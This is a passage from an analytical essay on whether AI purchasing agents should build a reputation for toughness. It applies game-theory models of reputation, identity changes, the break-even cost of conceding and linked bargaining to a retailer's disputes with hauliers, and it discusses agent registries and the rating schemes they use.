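Reviewers can invent their own labels, so a haulier could post "paid surcharge". But the registry bars only an agent's owner or authorised operators from rating it, and the retailer could get around that by opening a second wallet. The retailer could then post a hundred invented refusals on Base for about 27 cents, while a genuine display of toughness would cost it $5,000. A rival could post a hundred invented payments for the same 27 cents, so a sensible haulier would ignore both kinds of review.

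More recent figures show many more registrations but little sign of more activity per agent. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, reports that about 95% of agents on Ethereum were inactive in data up to 9 June 2026, and that agents rarely gave each other feedback. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered identities at more than 550,000 by October.

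A live counter run by ASPERN, which monitors agent-managed money, shows 941,317 registrations. Only 22% have a readable description. ASPERN tried to contact 2,579 agent hosts, and 683 answered. Nobody has audited these numbers, and they may cover more blockchains than the October figure does.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry tie feedback to verified payments, set a fixed scale for each label, and limit each principal's influence rather than each wallet's. These changes would make the service ratings more believable, but hauliers would still need a different kind of entry to learn how an agent behaves under pressure.

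### Identity without a blockchain

Other projects start from the internet's existing naming system. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft scheme that links an agent's name to its owner's domain name, backed by certificates and a public log of registrations. The example on the project's site puts a version number before the domain name.

If companies changed the version number with every new model or prompt, a haulier could see which payments came from an older version and still find all the payments under the retailer's domain. Anyone can buy a new domain cheaply, but an established retailer can't easily abandon the one its customers know. But a company with an embarrassing record has a reason to announce a new version when little has changed, so the version number is only as reliable as the company that sets it.

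In *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, was joining a project to show who stands behind an agent. That would address the question of who the agent's principal is. Neither project's main purpose is to record how an agent behaved in earlier disputes.

### The price of a new name

Gatta and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick (2001), among others, for the point that reputation constrains people less when they can replace their names cheaply. In the case of the twenty hauliers, resisting a demand early in the series cost the agent $1,000 more than paying, and only preserved the reputation it already had. If a new name costs $100 and hauliers treat it exactly like the old one, the agent does better to pay the haulier and change its name. The damage to its reputation then costs it $100, instead of the whole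 benefit of deterring later hauliers.

Hauliers would not treat new names that generously for long, because the agents that take them will mostly be ones that gave way. An agent that has spent $5,000 to look tough will keep its name, since changing it would erase a record of toughness as readily as a record of weakness.

Suppose hauliers think there is a 30% chance that a genuine newcomer would leave over a surcharge, and a 5% chance that an agent that changed its name after paying one would. If new names are split evenly between the two groups and hauliers can't tell them apart, they should assume a 17.5% chance for every new name. Renaming therefore helps agents that backed down, but not enough to restore them to 30%, and it leads to more demands on genuine newcomers.

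Gatta and colleagues work out when reputation keeps an agent honest under these conditions. In their model, an agent handles business for clients. Better ratings bring it more business, and so does a longer record behind those ratings. In each period it can serve its clients honestly and earn a fee, *f*, on each unit of business. Or it can cheat, take a share, θ, of the business entrusted to it, and start again with a poor reputation. The weight it gives the next period relative to the present one is β, which is less than 1. When reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit to forfeit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

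θ > *f* / (1 − β).

A better reputation makes cheating less tempting if θ is smaller than the right-hand side, which is the present value of all future fees on one unit of business. The condition therefore compares the gain from one theft with all future income from staying honest. A good reputation raises both, because clients entrust more money to an agent they think well of.

The condition shows only whether temptation rises or falls. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of starting again. In the paper's baseline figures, the fee is 6%, the thief takes 70%, a newcomer gets 1% of the largest possible volume of business, and starting again costs 5% of that volume. The table applies the paper's formula for slow-moving reputations to these figures and to a case where starting again is free.

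| Weight on the next period (β) | Starting again costs 5% | Starting again is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Cheats once it has more than 45% of the largest volume | Always cheats |
| 0.95 | Never cheats | Cheats only while it has less than 27% of the largest volume |

The more patient agent behaves roughly as one would hope, because an established reputation is still worth keeping, even though free names let the agent cheat while it is small. The less patient agent is more worrying when names are costly, because it cheats only after clients have learned to trust it. The formula assumes that a newcomer's reputation hardly grows, so starting again under a new name would be more attractive where ratings build up quickly.

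Cheating a client is more like bluffing than like paying a surcharge, so the model applies mainly to a reputation for honesty. Once hauliers have learned to believe an agent, it could bluff over the largest contract of the year and then change its name. Hauliers should therefore be most careful about believing a threat when the stakes are far above the agent's usual business and its principal is unknown.

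Gatta and colleagues also compare agents that must start again after cheating with agents that keep their damaged names. Other things being equal, cheating is more tempting for an agent that keeps its name if its damaged reputation is still better than a newcomer's. A long record therefore protects an agent from one bad entry. It would also protect a retailer that has refused fifty surcharges and then pays one, unless hauliers reason as in Kreps and Wilson's model, where one payment would destroy the retailer's reputation.

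One remedy is to make new identities worth less. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each agent sets a monetary limit on its trust in another, and a payment goes through only if chains of these trust links connect the payer to the seller with enough room for the payment. Suppose two links, each with a $10 limit, lead from a group of honest agents to a group of dishonest ones. The dishonest agents can create thousands of new identities and declare unlimited trust in one another. But every payment into their group has to cross those two links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk there at any time. A new seller can pay a fee to get its first link.

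In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit. The design is still a prototype. Its limits reflect the risk of bad service, so others can't infer whether the retailer gives in to surcharges from the fact that a haulier would trust it with $10,000.

### What the record leaves out, and who reads it

Many of an agent's dealings never reach a public record. Readers who replied to OB-David suggested that there might be much more activity elsewhere than the sparse feedback on Ethereum shows. In a freight dispute, the two companies might settle by phone after their agents had reached deadlock, and the log would show the refusal but not the payment that followed. The log would also have no entry for surcharges that hauliers decided against.

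Some systems also discard old entries on purpose. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service without a blockchain where an agent can look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. A rating loses half its weight every three days, so about a thousandth is left after a month. Scores run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5, and one terrible rating lowers a newcomer's score only to about 0.46.

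Cairn rates qualities such as accuracy and cost. If a record of disputes worked on the same principle, the effect of a single payment on an agent's score would fade within weeks, and so would the effect of standing firm. If an agent's reputation deterred every haulier, there would be no new disputes to rate and its score would drift back to neutral, so the retailer would have to keep fighting disputes to maintain that reputation.

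Whether a record follows an agent also depends on how counterparties search. Chard and colleagues tested whether a description of a task would lead a user to the right entry. The right entry was among the first five results 34% of the time when its ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% for other entries. Someone searching this way for a partner would therefore often miss the badly rated entries. A haulier that already deals with the retailer can avoid this by looking up the retailer's name.

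It remains unclear how many counterparties check an agent's record. Xiong and colleagues showed that people can manipulate scores, but did not establish whether this changed anyone's decisions. In Payne's nuclear simulation, the models used their opponent's record, but the program had supplied it to them.

A counterparty might even gain by not knowing the record. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) consider players who can choose to forget and can prove they have. "Reputation doesn't work on the forgetful," they write. Their example is a gang that extorts money from a different business each day. An ordinary gang would rather accept a small payment than kill the owner, but it kills to look reckless so that later owners who hear about the murders will pay more. If all the owners publicly commit to forgetting, killing no longer builds a reputation. The gang then accepts small payments,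 and the owners offer no more than that.

The hauliers in the freight case are in the same position as the owners. If none of the twenty could learn how the retailer had treated the others, resisting one haulier would not deter the rest, and the agent would pay each of them. A concession would do no further damage only because the retailer would have no useful reputation to lose.

Forgetting helps only if everyone does it. Schlegel and Sun note that a single owner who forgets gains nothing, because the gang will still kill him as a warning to the rest. Similarly, a haulier gains nothing by ignoring the log while nineteen others read it, because the agent still has a reason to resist that haulier. The hauliers would do better as a group if nobody could read the log, but each has a reason to read it as long as the others do.

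Others must also be able to believe that the agent has forgotten. A company can wipe its agent's memory but keep a copy elsewhere, or let the agent look up the log again an hour later. Schlegel and Sun suggest running agents on hardware that can prove it deleted the specified data, although researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware.

They also apply the idea to a buyer and a seller who each wait for the other to give in. If the buyer visibly gives up the ability to remember how long the bargaining has lasted, the seller can't wear him down, and in one solution the seller concedes at once. A language-model agent that starts every exchange with an empty memory has this advantage only if it refuses every time. If it has a 5% chance of paying the surcharge each time a haulier asks, and no memory of having refused before, a haulier that asks twenty times has a 64% chance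 of collecting it.

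## When defending a reputation costs more than it returns

Suppose hauliers can look up the retailer's record and are more likely to add surcharges of their own if it shows a payment. The agent may still do better to pay, because preventing those surcharges also costs money.

Let *c* be how much more it costs to resist the present demand than to yield. Suppose *N* disputes could follow, and a demand in any of them would cost the agent *L*. If the agent resists now, each later opponent makes a demand with probability *q*. If it yields, that probability rises to *kq*. Resisting therefore prevents *N*(*kq* − *q*) demands on average, so the agent should resist only if

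*c* < *N* · *q* · (*k* − 1) · *L*.

If there are twenty later disputes, each demand leads to a $10 loss, and conceding doubles the chance of a demand, the limit is $10 when *q* is 0.05 and $80 when *q* is 0.4. Doubling a 5% chance adds one demand over the twenty disputes, while doubling a 40% chance adds eight. In the statistics on states, a country that had yielded was more than twice as likely to face a challenge, but whether it should have fought also depends on how often challenges would have come anyway.

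In the original freight figures, resisting costs $3,000 more than paying, and each later surcharge would cost $2,000. If paying doubles the chance that each of twenty later suppliers tries a surcharge, the agent should resist when more than 7.5% of them would have tried one anyway. Below that, it should pay and accept the damage to its reputation.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the agent has to prove itself only once. But some hauliers will demand payment even after it has resisted the first demand, and paying them would lose the reputation it had just defended. With *q* at 0.4, eight of the twenty ask anyway. Resisting the first demand and those eight costs $45,000, while paying the first and the sixteen that would follow costs $34,000. Under the rule, the agent should resist because the limit is $16,000, even though resisting every demand costs more than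 paying.

If the agent has to resist every demand to keep its reputation, resisting pays only if

*c* < *N* · *q* · (*k* − 1) · *L* / (1 + *N* · *q*).

As the number of disputes grows, the right-hand side approaches (*k* − 1)*L*. For the retailer, a payment must therefore multiply the chance of a surcharge by more than 2.5, however many hauliers there are. If one concession makes every later challenger come forward, and the defender gives later disputes less weight, the calculation gives the limit Milgrom and Roberts derived for a long series.

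Other omissions are easier to correct. If the retailer gives each dispute 10% less weight than the one before, twenty later disputes count as about eight. A payment may also lead hauliers to make larger demands as well as more frequent ones, which raises the cost of yielding. *k* should include only the increase caused by the concession, not any caused by a weakness hauliers can already see. The cost of resisting can also change, for example if a surrogate goal makes an opponent's threats less harmful to the principal.

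*k* may not even be above 1. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a small attack that a larger one may follow. The model has one solution in which letting the small attack pass is a sign of strength, and another in which it is a sign of weakness. If observers read a concession as strength, *k* is below 1 and resisting gains no reputation. A large retailer that pays a $50 parking charge without comment may be in this position, since arguing over $50 could suggest it was short of money.

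### When fighting uses up the means to fight

The agent can credibly threaten to leave a haulier only if it has a replacement. Suppose a rival has enough spare trucks to replace just one of the retailer's twenty hauliers. If the agent leaves the first haulier that adds a surcharge, it shows that it was willing to leave, but it uses up the spare trucks, so the other nineteen can add surcharges without being replaced. If the agent pays the surcharge, the spare trucks stay available, and the other hauliers still have to worry about being replaced.

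Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, models a central power that faces two possible challengers in turn. The power is either weak or strong enough to win what is at stake by fighting. If its resources are unlimited, the usual logic holds, and a weak power may fight the first challenger to look strong to the second. If they are limited, the first fight can deplete them so much that it prompts the second challenge. Treisman shows that when fighting uses a lot of resources, or when the stakes are very high or very low, the power gives way to the first challenger in every solution of the model.

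In those solutions, conceding does little harm to a power's reputation. If even a strong power would concede to save its forces, observers have no reason to take a concession as a sign of weakness. This explanation differs from Mercer's because the observers are reasoning correctly, not excusing a retreat they welcomed.

The idea is old, as Treisman acknowledges. In Thucydides's account, Pericles warned the Athenians that giving in to Sparta's ultimatum would bring a greater demand. But he also told them to abandon their land to the Spartan army, because their colonies would revolt if Athens had too few troops left to send against them. Machiavelli opposed yielding to threats from a single enemy, but advised a ruler with several enemies to hand over some possessions to one of them.

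Treisman's modern cases are the British Empire, where selective concessions apparently slowed the decline, and Spain under Philip IV, which sped up its decline by fighting for its reputation however much it lost. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the two empires also differed in many other ways. The model also matters less to a retailer with plenty of alternatives. If the rival could replace all twenty hauliers, leaving one would use up very little.

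### Two bargainers who may both be stubborn

The break-even rule also treats opponents as passive, though an opponent with a reputation of its own will be deciding how long to hold out, just as the agent is. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses two bargainers who must divide a sum of money. Each may be a commitment type, who always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least as good, and refuses anything less. An ordinary bargainer can copy a commitment type.

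Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, an ordinary bargainer can in effect only stick to its original demand or concede completely to the other side's. Compromising doesn't help, because the first bargainer to show flexibility reveals that it isn't committed, and then does best to concede at once. The two are therefore in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

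Suppose the retailer and a haulier can save $10,000 by planning routes together, and each demands 60% of it. Whoever concedes gets $4,000 and the other gets $6,000. Neither gets anything until one concedes, and each week of delay reduces the money's value to both by 1%. The agent's reputation, the probability that it is a commitment type, is 0.05, and the haulier's is 0.10.

Waiting one week costs an ordinary bargainer $40, which is 1% of the $4,000 it could have by conceding. If the other side concedes during that week, it gains an extra $2,000. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding when the other side concedes at a rate of 2% a week. In general, if both sides demand a share α and discount the future at rate *r*, each concedes at the rate

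*r*(1 − α) / (2α − 1).

Each week without a concession makes a bargainer look more like a commitment type, so its reputation also grows by 2% a week. At that rate, the haulier's reputation would reach certainty after about 115 weeks and the agent's after about 150.

These two dates have to coincide. Otherwise, an ordinary agent would concede as soon as it was certain that the haulier never would. The haulier would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so the agent would have no reason to wait. The side with the weaker reputation therefore concedes at the start with probability 1 minus the ratio of the two reputations, which here is 1 − 0.05/0.10, or one half. If it doesn't concede, Bayes' rule raises its reputation to 0.10, the same as the other side's.

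An ordinary haulier gets $6,000 at once half of the time. In the other half, it expects only the equivalent of $4,000, because the cost of waiting offsets what it might gain by winning. So it expects $5,000 on average, while an ordinary agent expects $4,000.

This is why a reputation for toughness is profitable between two parties. If the agent's reputation were 0.20 instead of 0.05, half of the time the haulier would be the one to concede immediately, and the agent would expect $5,000. But the agent gains only once its reputation exceeds the haulier's. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 would cost the haulier $1,000 and gain the agent nothing, because both would then hold out and the $1,000 would be lost to delay.

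A bargainer can also make up for a poor reputation by asking for less. Levin's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining and Reputation*, give formulas for unequal demands. Suppose the agent asks for 45% instead of 60%, and the haulier still thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is committed to its demand. The haulier then becomes the weaker side and concedes immediately about 12% of the time. The agent's expected share rises by only about $60, but two ordinary bargainers would settle within 27 weeks instead of 115.

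Reputation can also matter less than this example suggests. Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the chance that a bargainer is truly stubborn approaches zero. If there are also many demands that a stubborn bargainer might make, patience determines the division, and a bargainer that discounts the future half as fast as its opponent gets two thirds of the money.

### One reputation in two disputes

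In the two-party model, the agent can concede without anyone else learning about it. In *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), one player bargains with two others at the same time, and all three see every concession. The central player is either committed in both disputes or in neither.

Suppose the retailer has the same $10,000 dispute with each of two hauliers. The large haulier's reputation is 0.20, the small one's is 0.05, and the agent's is 0.10. If the disputes were private, the agent would be the weaker side against the large haulier and the stronger side against the small one. It would expect $4,000 from the dispute with the large haulier and $5,000 from the dispute with the small one.

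When concessions are public, giving way to either haulier shows both hauliers that the agent isn't committed. The agent's reputation then drops to zero, so by the formula for immediate concessions it also gives way to the other haulier at once. An ordinary agent can get $8,000 by conceding, so each week of waiting costs it $80 instead of $40. The large haulier has the strongest reputation and initially waits. During that time the agent gains from holding out only if the small haulier concedes, which would bring it an extra $2,000, so the small haulier has to concede at a rate of 4% a week instead of 2%.

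As a result, the small haulier's reputation also grows twice as fast while it holds out. It rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in about 35 weeks, exactly as long as the agent's takes to rise from 0.10 to 0.20, so neither has to concede at the start to catch up. The agent has now lost an advantage worth $1,000, because in a private dispute the small haulier would have given way immediately half the time.

The table applies the formulas to an agent with different reputations, facing the same two hauliers.

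| The agent's reputation | Expected total if the disputes are private | Expected total if concessions are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.10 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.15 | $9,333 | $9,111 |
| 0.20 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| 0.40 | $10,750 | $10,750 |

The central player never gains from the disputes being linked, and she loses when her reputation lies between those of the other two. Doubling the agent's reputation from 0.05 to 0.10 is worth $1,000 when the disputes are private and nothing when they are public. An agent at least as reputable as both hauliers loses nothing, so the model isn't a general argument against being tough.

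The large haulier also loses, expecting about $4,380 when the agent's reputation is 0.10, instead of the $5,000 it would get in private. The small haulier does no worse, and it gains if the agent has more at stake with the large one. If the dispute with the large haulier were over $30,000, the agent would concede to both immediately 29% of the time, even though its reputation is twice the small haulier's. The small haulier would then expect about $4,590 instead of $4,000. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this could explain why small creditors sometimes get good terms from a government that is also negotiating with larger ones, though they don't test it on data.

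The loss doesn't depend on commitment types being common. In the example, it would still be $1,000 if all three reputations were a thousand times smaller. The central player can also lose when she bargains with one opponent after the other, even if all three players start with equal reputations.

### An agent with many counterparties

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser wrote about governments and firms, so applying their model to software agents is an inference. But their assumption that a player is committed in every dispute or in none probably suits copies of one agent better than a government, unless the agent's instructions distinguish between disputes.

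Having more counterparties also makes it more likely that at least one has a stronger reputation than the agent. If each haulier independently has a 10% chance of this, the chance that at least one does rises from 19% with two hauliers to 88% with twenty. The agent would then often be in the middle, where the loss occurs. This conclusion is less certain than the result for two opponents, since Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser give only a numerical example with three.

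One way to avoid the loss is to keep one dispute from affecting the others. The retailer could base the agent's limit on its costs in each dispute. It could also keep its settlements private, but partial secrecy may be worse than none. In another version of the model, outsiders see that two parties have settled but not which of them conceded. Since a commitment type never concedes, any settlement makes the central player look less committed, even if the other side gave way. She can then lose even if she began with the strongest reputation. A log that shows the date of each settlement but hides the terms could have the same effect on the retailer.

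An agent might also be able to refuse a demand without any reputation. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) models a bargainer that can't tell how many rounds remain. The other side would like to wait until the deadline and say "take it or leave it", but this bargainer may refuse because it thinks there is time for a better offer. Wittbrodt gives the example of a committee whose mandate specifies which proposals it may accept, regardless of how many chances are left. A purchasing agent with a fixed instruction could work the same way.

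Such an agent doesn't always do better. The model also has a solution in which the bargainer accepts whatever the other side prefers. In a third solution, both sides choose partly at random, and the deadline sometimes passes with no deal. The retailer might then lose a haulier over a surcharge it would rather have paid.

### What a tough reputation costs

Beyond what an agent gives up to acquire it, a tough reputation may make later disputes harder. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth studied 58 cases in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had previously backed down under pressure from the same attacker, but also if it had refused to compromise. Defenders did better when they answered the attacker's moves in kind.

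Part of the penalty for intransigence may be a selection effect. Fearon (1994) argues in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* that once a crisis has begun, threats by a defender with visibly strong interests should fail more often, because an opponent that challenges such a defender must be unusually determined. The same reasoning should apply to a defender known for never compromising, so Huth's result is weak evidence that toughness does more harm than good overall.

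Another reason to expect resistance to a strong actor's demands is that weaker opponents want to protect their own reputations. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, asks why states so often fail to coerce much weaker opponents. His answer, as he puts it in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, is that the weaker states fight to deter future challenges from a power that can't credibly promise to restrain itself. The stronger the challenger, the more they have to fear from its next demand.

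A small haulier might use the break-even rule to decide whether to give in to a retailer known for walking away from deals. Suppose the retailer demands a discount worth $1,000. The haulier expects that agreeing will raise the chance of another such demand by 50 percentage points in each of the next four years, an expected cost of $2,000 in total. It will refuse unless refusing costs at least $2,000 more than the discount itself. The retailer's reputation makes its threat to walk away believable, but it also makes giving in more expensive for the haulier.

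In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that a challenger can solve the problem by reducing its demand or adding a payment, if it knows how much the target worries about its reputation. In his view, military strength makes this harder by contributing to gaps in what the challenger knows. The retailer might instead fix the haulier's rates for four years, so that agreeing to one discount could not lead to another. Sechser's account is one of several, and he lists others who think that strong states demand too much or that opponents take advantage of American reluctance to kill civilians.

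The danger may also depend on what the threat is for. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser reports Posen's argument that giving in to a compellent threat, which is meant to make the target do something, invites further demands, while giving in to a deterrent threat, which is meant to stop it from acting, does not. On this argument, a haulier loses little by dropping a surcharge it wanted to add when the agent threatens to leave, but has more reason to resist if the agent uses the same threat to cut an existing rate. A retailer might therefore keep most of the benefit of a tough reputation by using it only to defend its existing terms.

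Reputations can also make fighting more common among everyone who has one. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extends the standard hawk-dove model, in which animals competing for food or territory are either prepared to fight ("hawks") or give way ("doves"). Johnstone adds onlookers that watch other animals' contests and adjust their behaviour to the result. The onlookers avoid some fights by giving way to animals that have won before. But this makes winning more valuable, so animals become more aggressive, which causes more fights than the onlookers avoid.

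Suppose that without onlookers each animal is prepared to fight half the time. A fight requires both to be prepared, so a quarter of contests turn into fights. With onlookers, each animal is prepared to fight 60% of the time, which would turn 36% of contests into fights if animals met at random. Even if the onlookers' caution lowers that to 30%, there are more fights than without onlookers. A later extension, *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (2012), finds that onlookers generally make fights more common among relatives too, although in one version they can make fights rarer.

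In Johnstone's model, each animal gains by fighting for its reputation, even though all the animals would suffer less if none could watch the others fight. Purchasing agents could end up in the same position if their disputes were logged publicly. Each retailer would have a reason to leave a haulier over a small surcharge, and retailers and hauliers together would lose more business than if suppliers couldn't read about disputes they weren't part of.

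### The defenders' reply

Those who favour firmness can answer that most of these costs occur once, while the benefits recur with every opponent that stays away. Treisman, who disagrees with them, reports their view that yielding is most dangerous when there are many potential challengers. The chain-store models support this, as does the break-even rule, whose limit is proportional to *N*. With *q* at 0.05 and a doubled chance, the retailer should pay under this rule if it has twenty later suppliers but resist if it has more than thirty. An agent that negotiates every day could easily have hundreds of later opponents.

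Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm. A country with several restless regions has many potential challengers, and each can see how the government treats the others. As with disputes between states, though, a weak government might both concede more and attract more rebels.

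But the argument from numbers fails if the agent has to keep proving itself, because more opponents then also mean more demands to resist. For example, two retailers might each expect 200 later disputes with suppliers. For either retailer, paying now would lead 80 of those suppliers to add a $2,000 surcharge.

| Suppliers that add a surcharge even if the agent has always resisted | Cost of resisting every demand, including the present one | Cost of paying every demand |
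|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | $25,000 | $162,000 |
| 40 of 200 | $205,000 | $162,000 |

Only the first retailer should defend its reputation. Both retailers face the same number of potential challengers, and the same number would come forward after a concession. But the first retailer's reputation deters nearly all of them, as in the chain-store models, while the second has to defend its reputation forty more times. A retailer can estimate its position fairly easily by counting how many suppliers still try a surcharge after seeing it refuse one.
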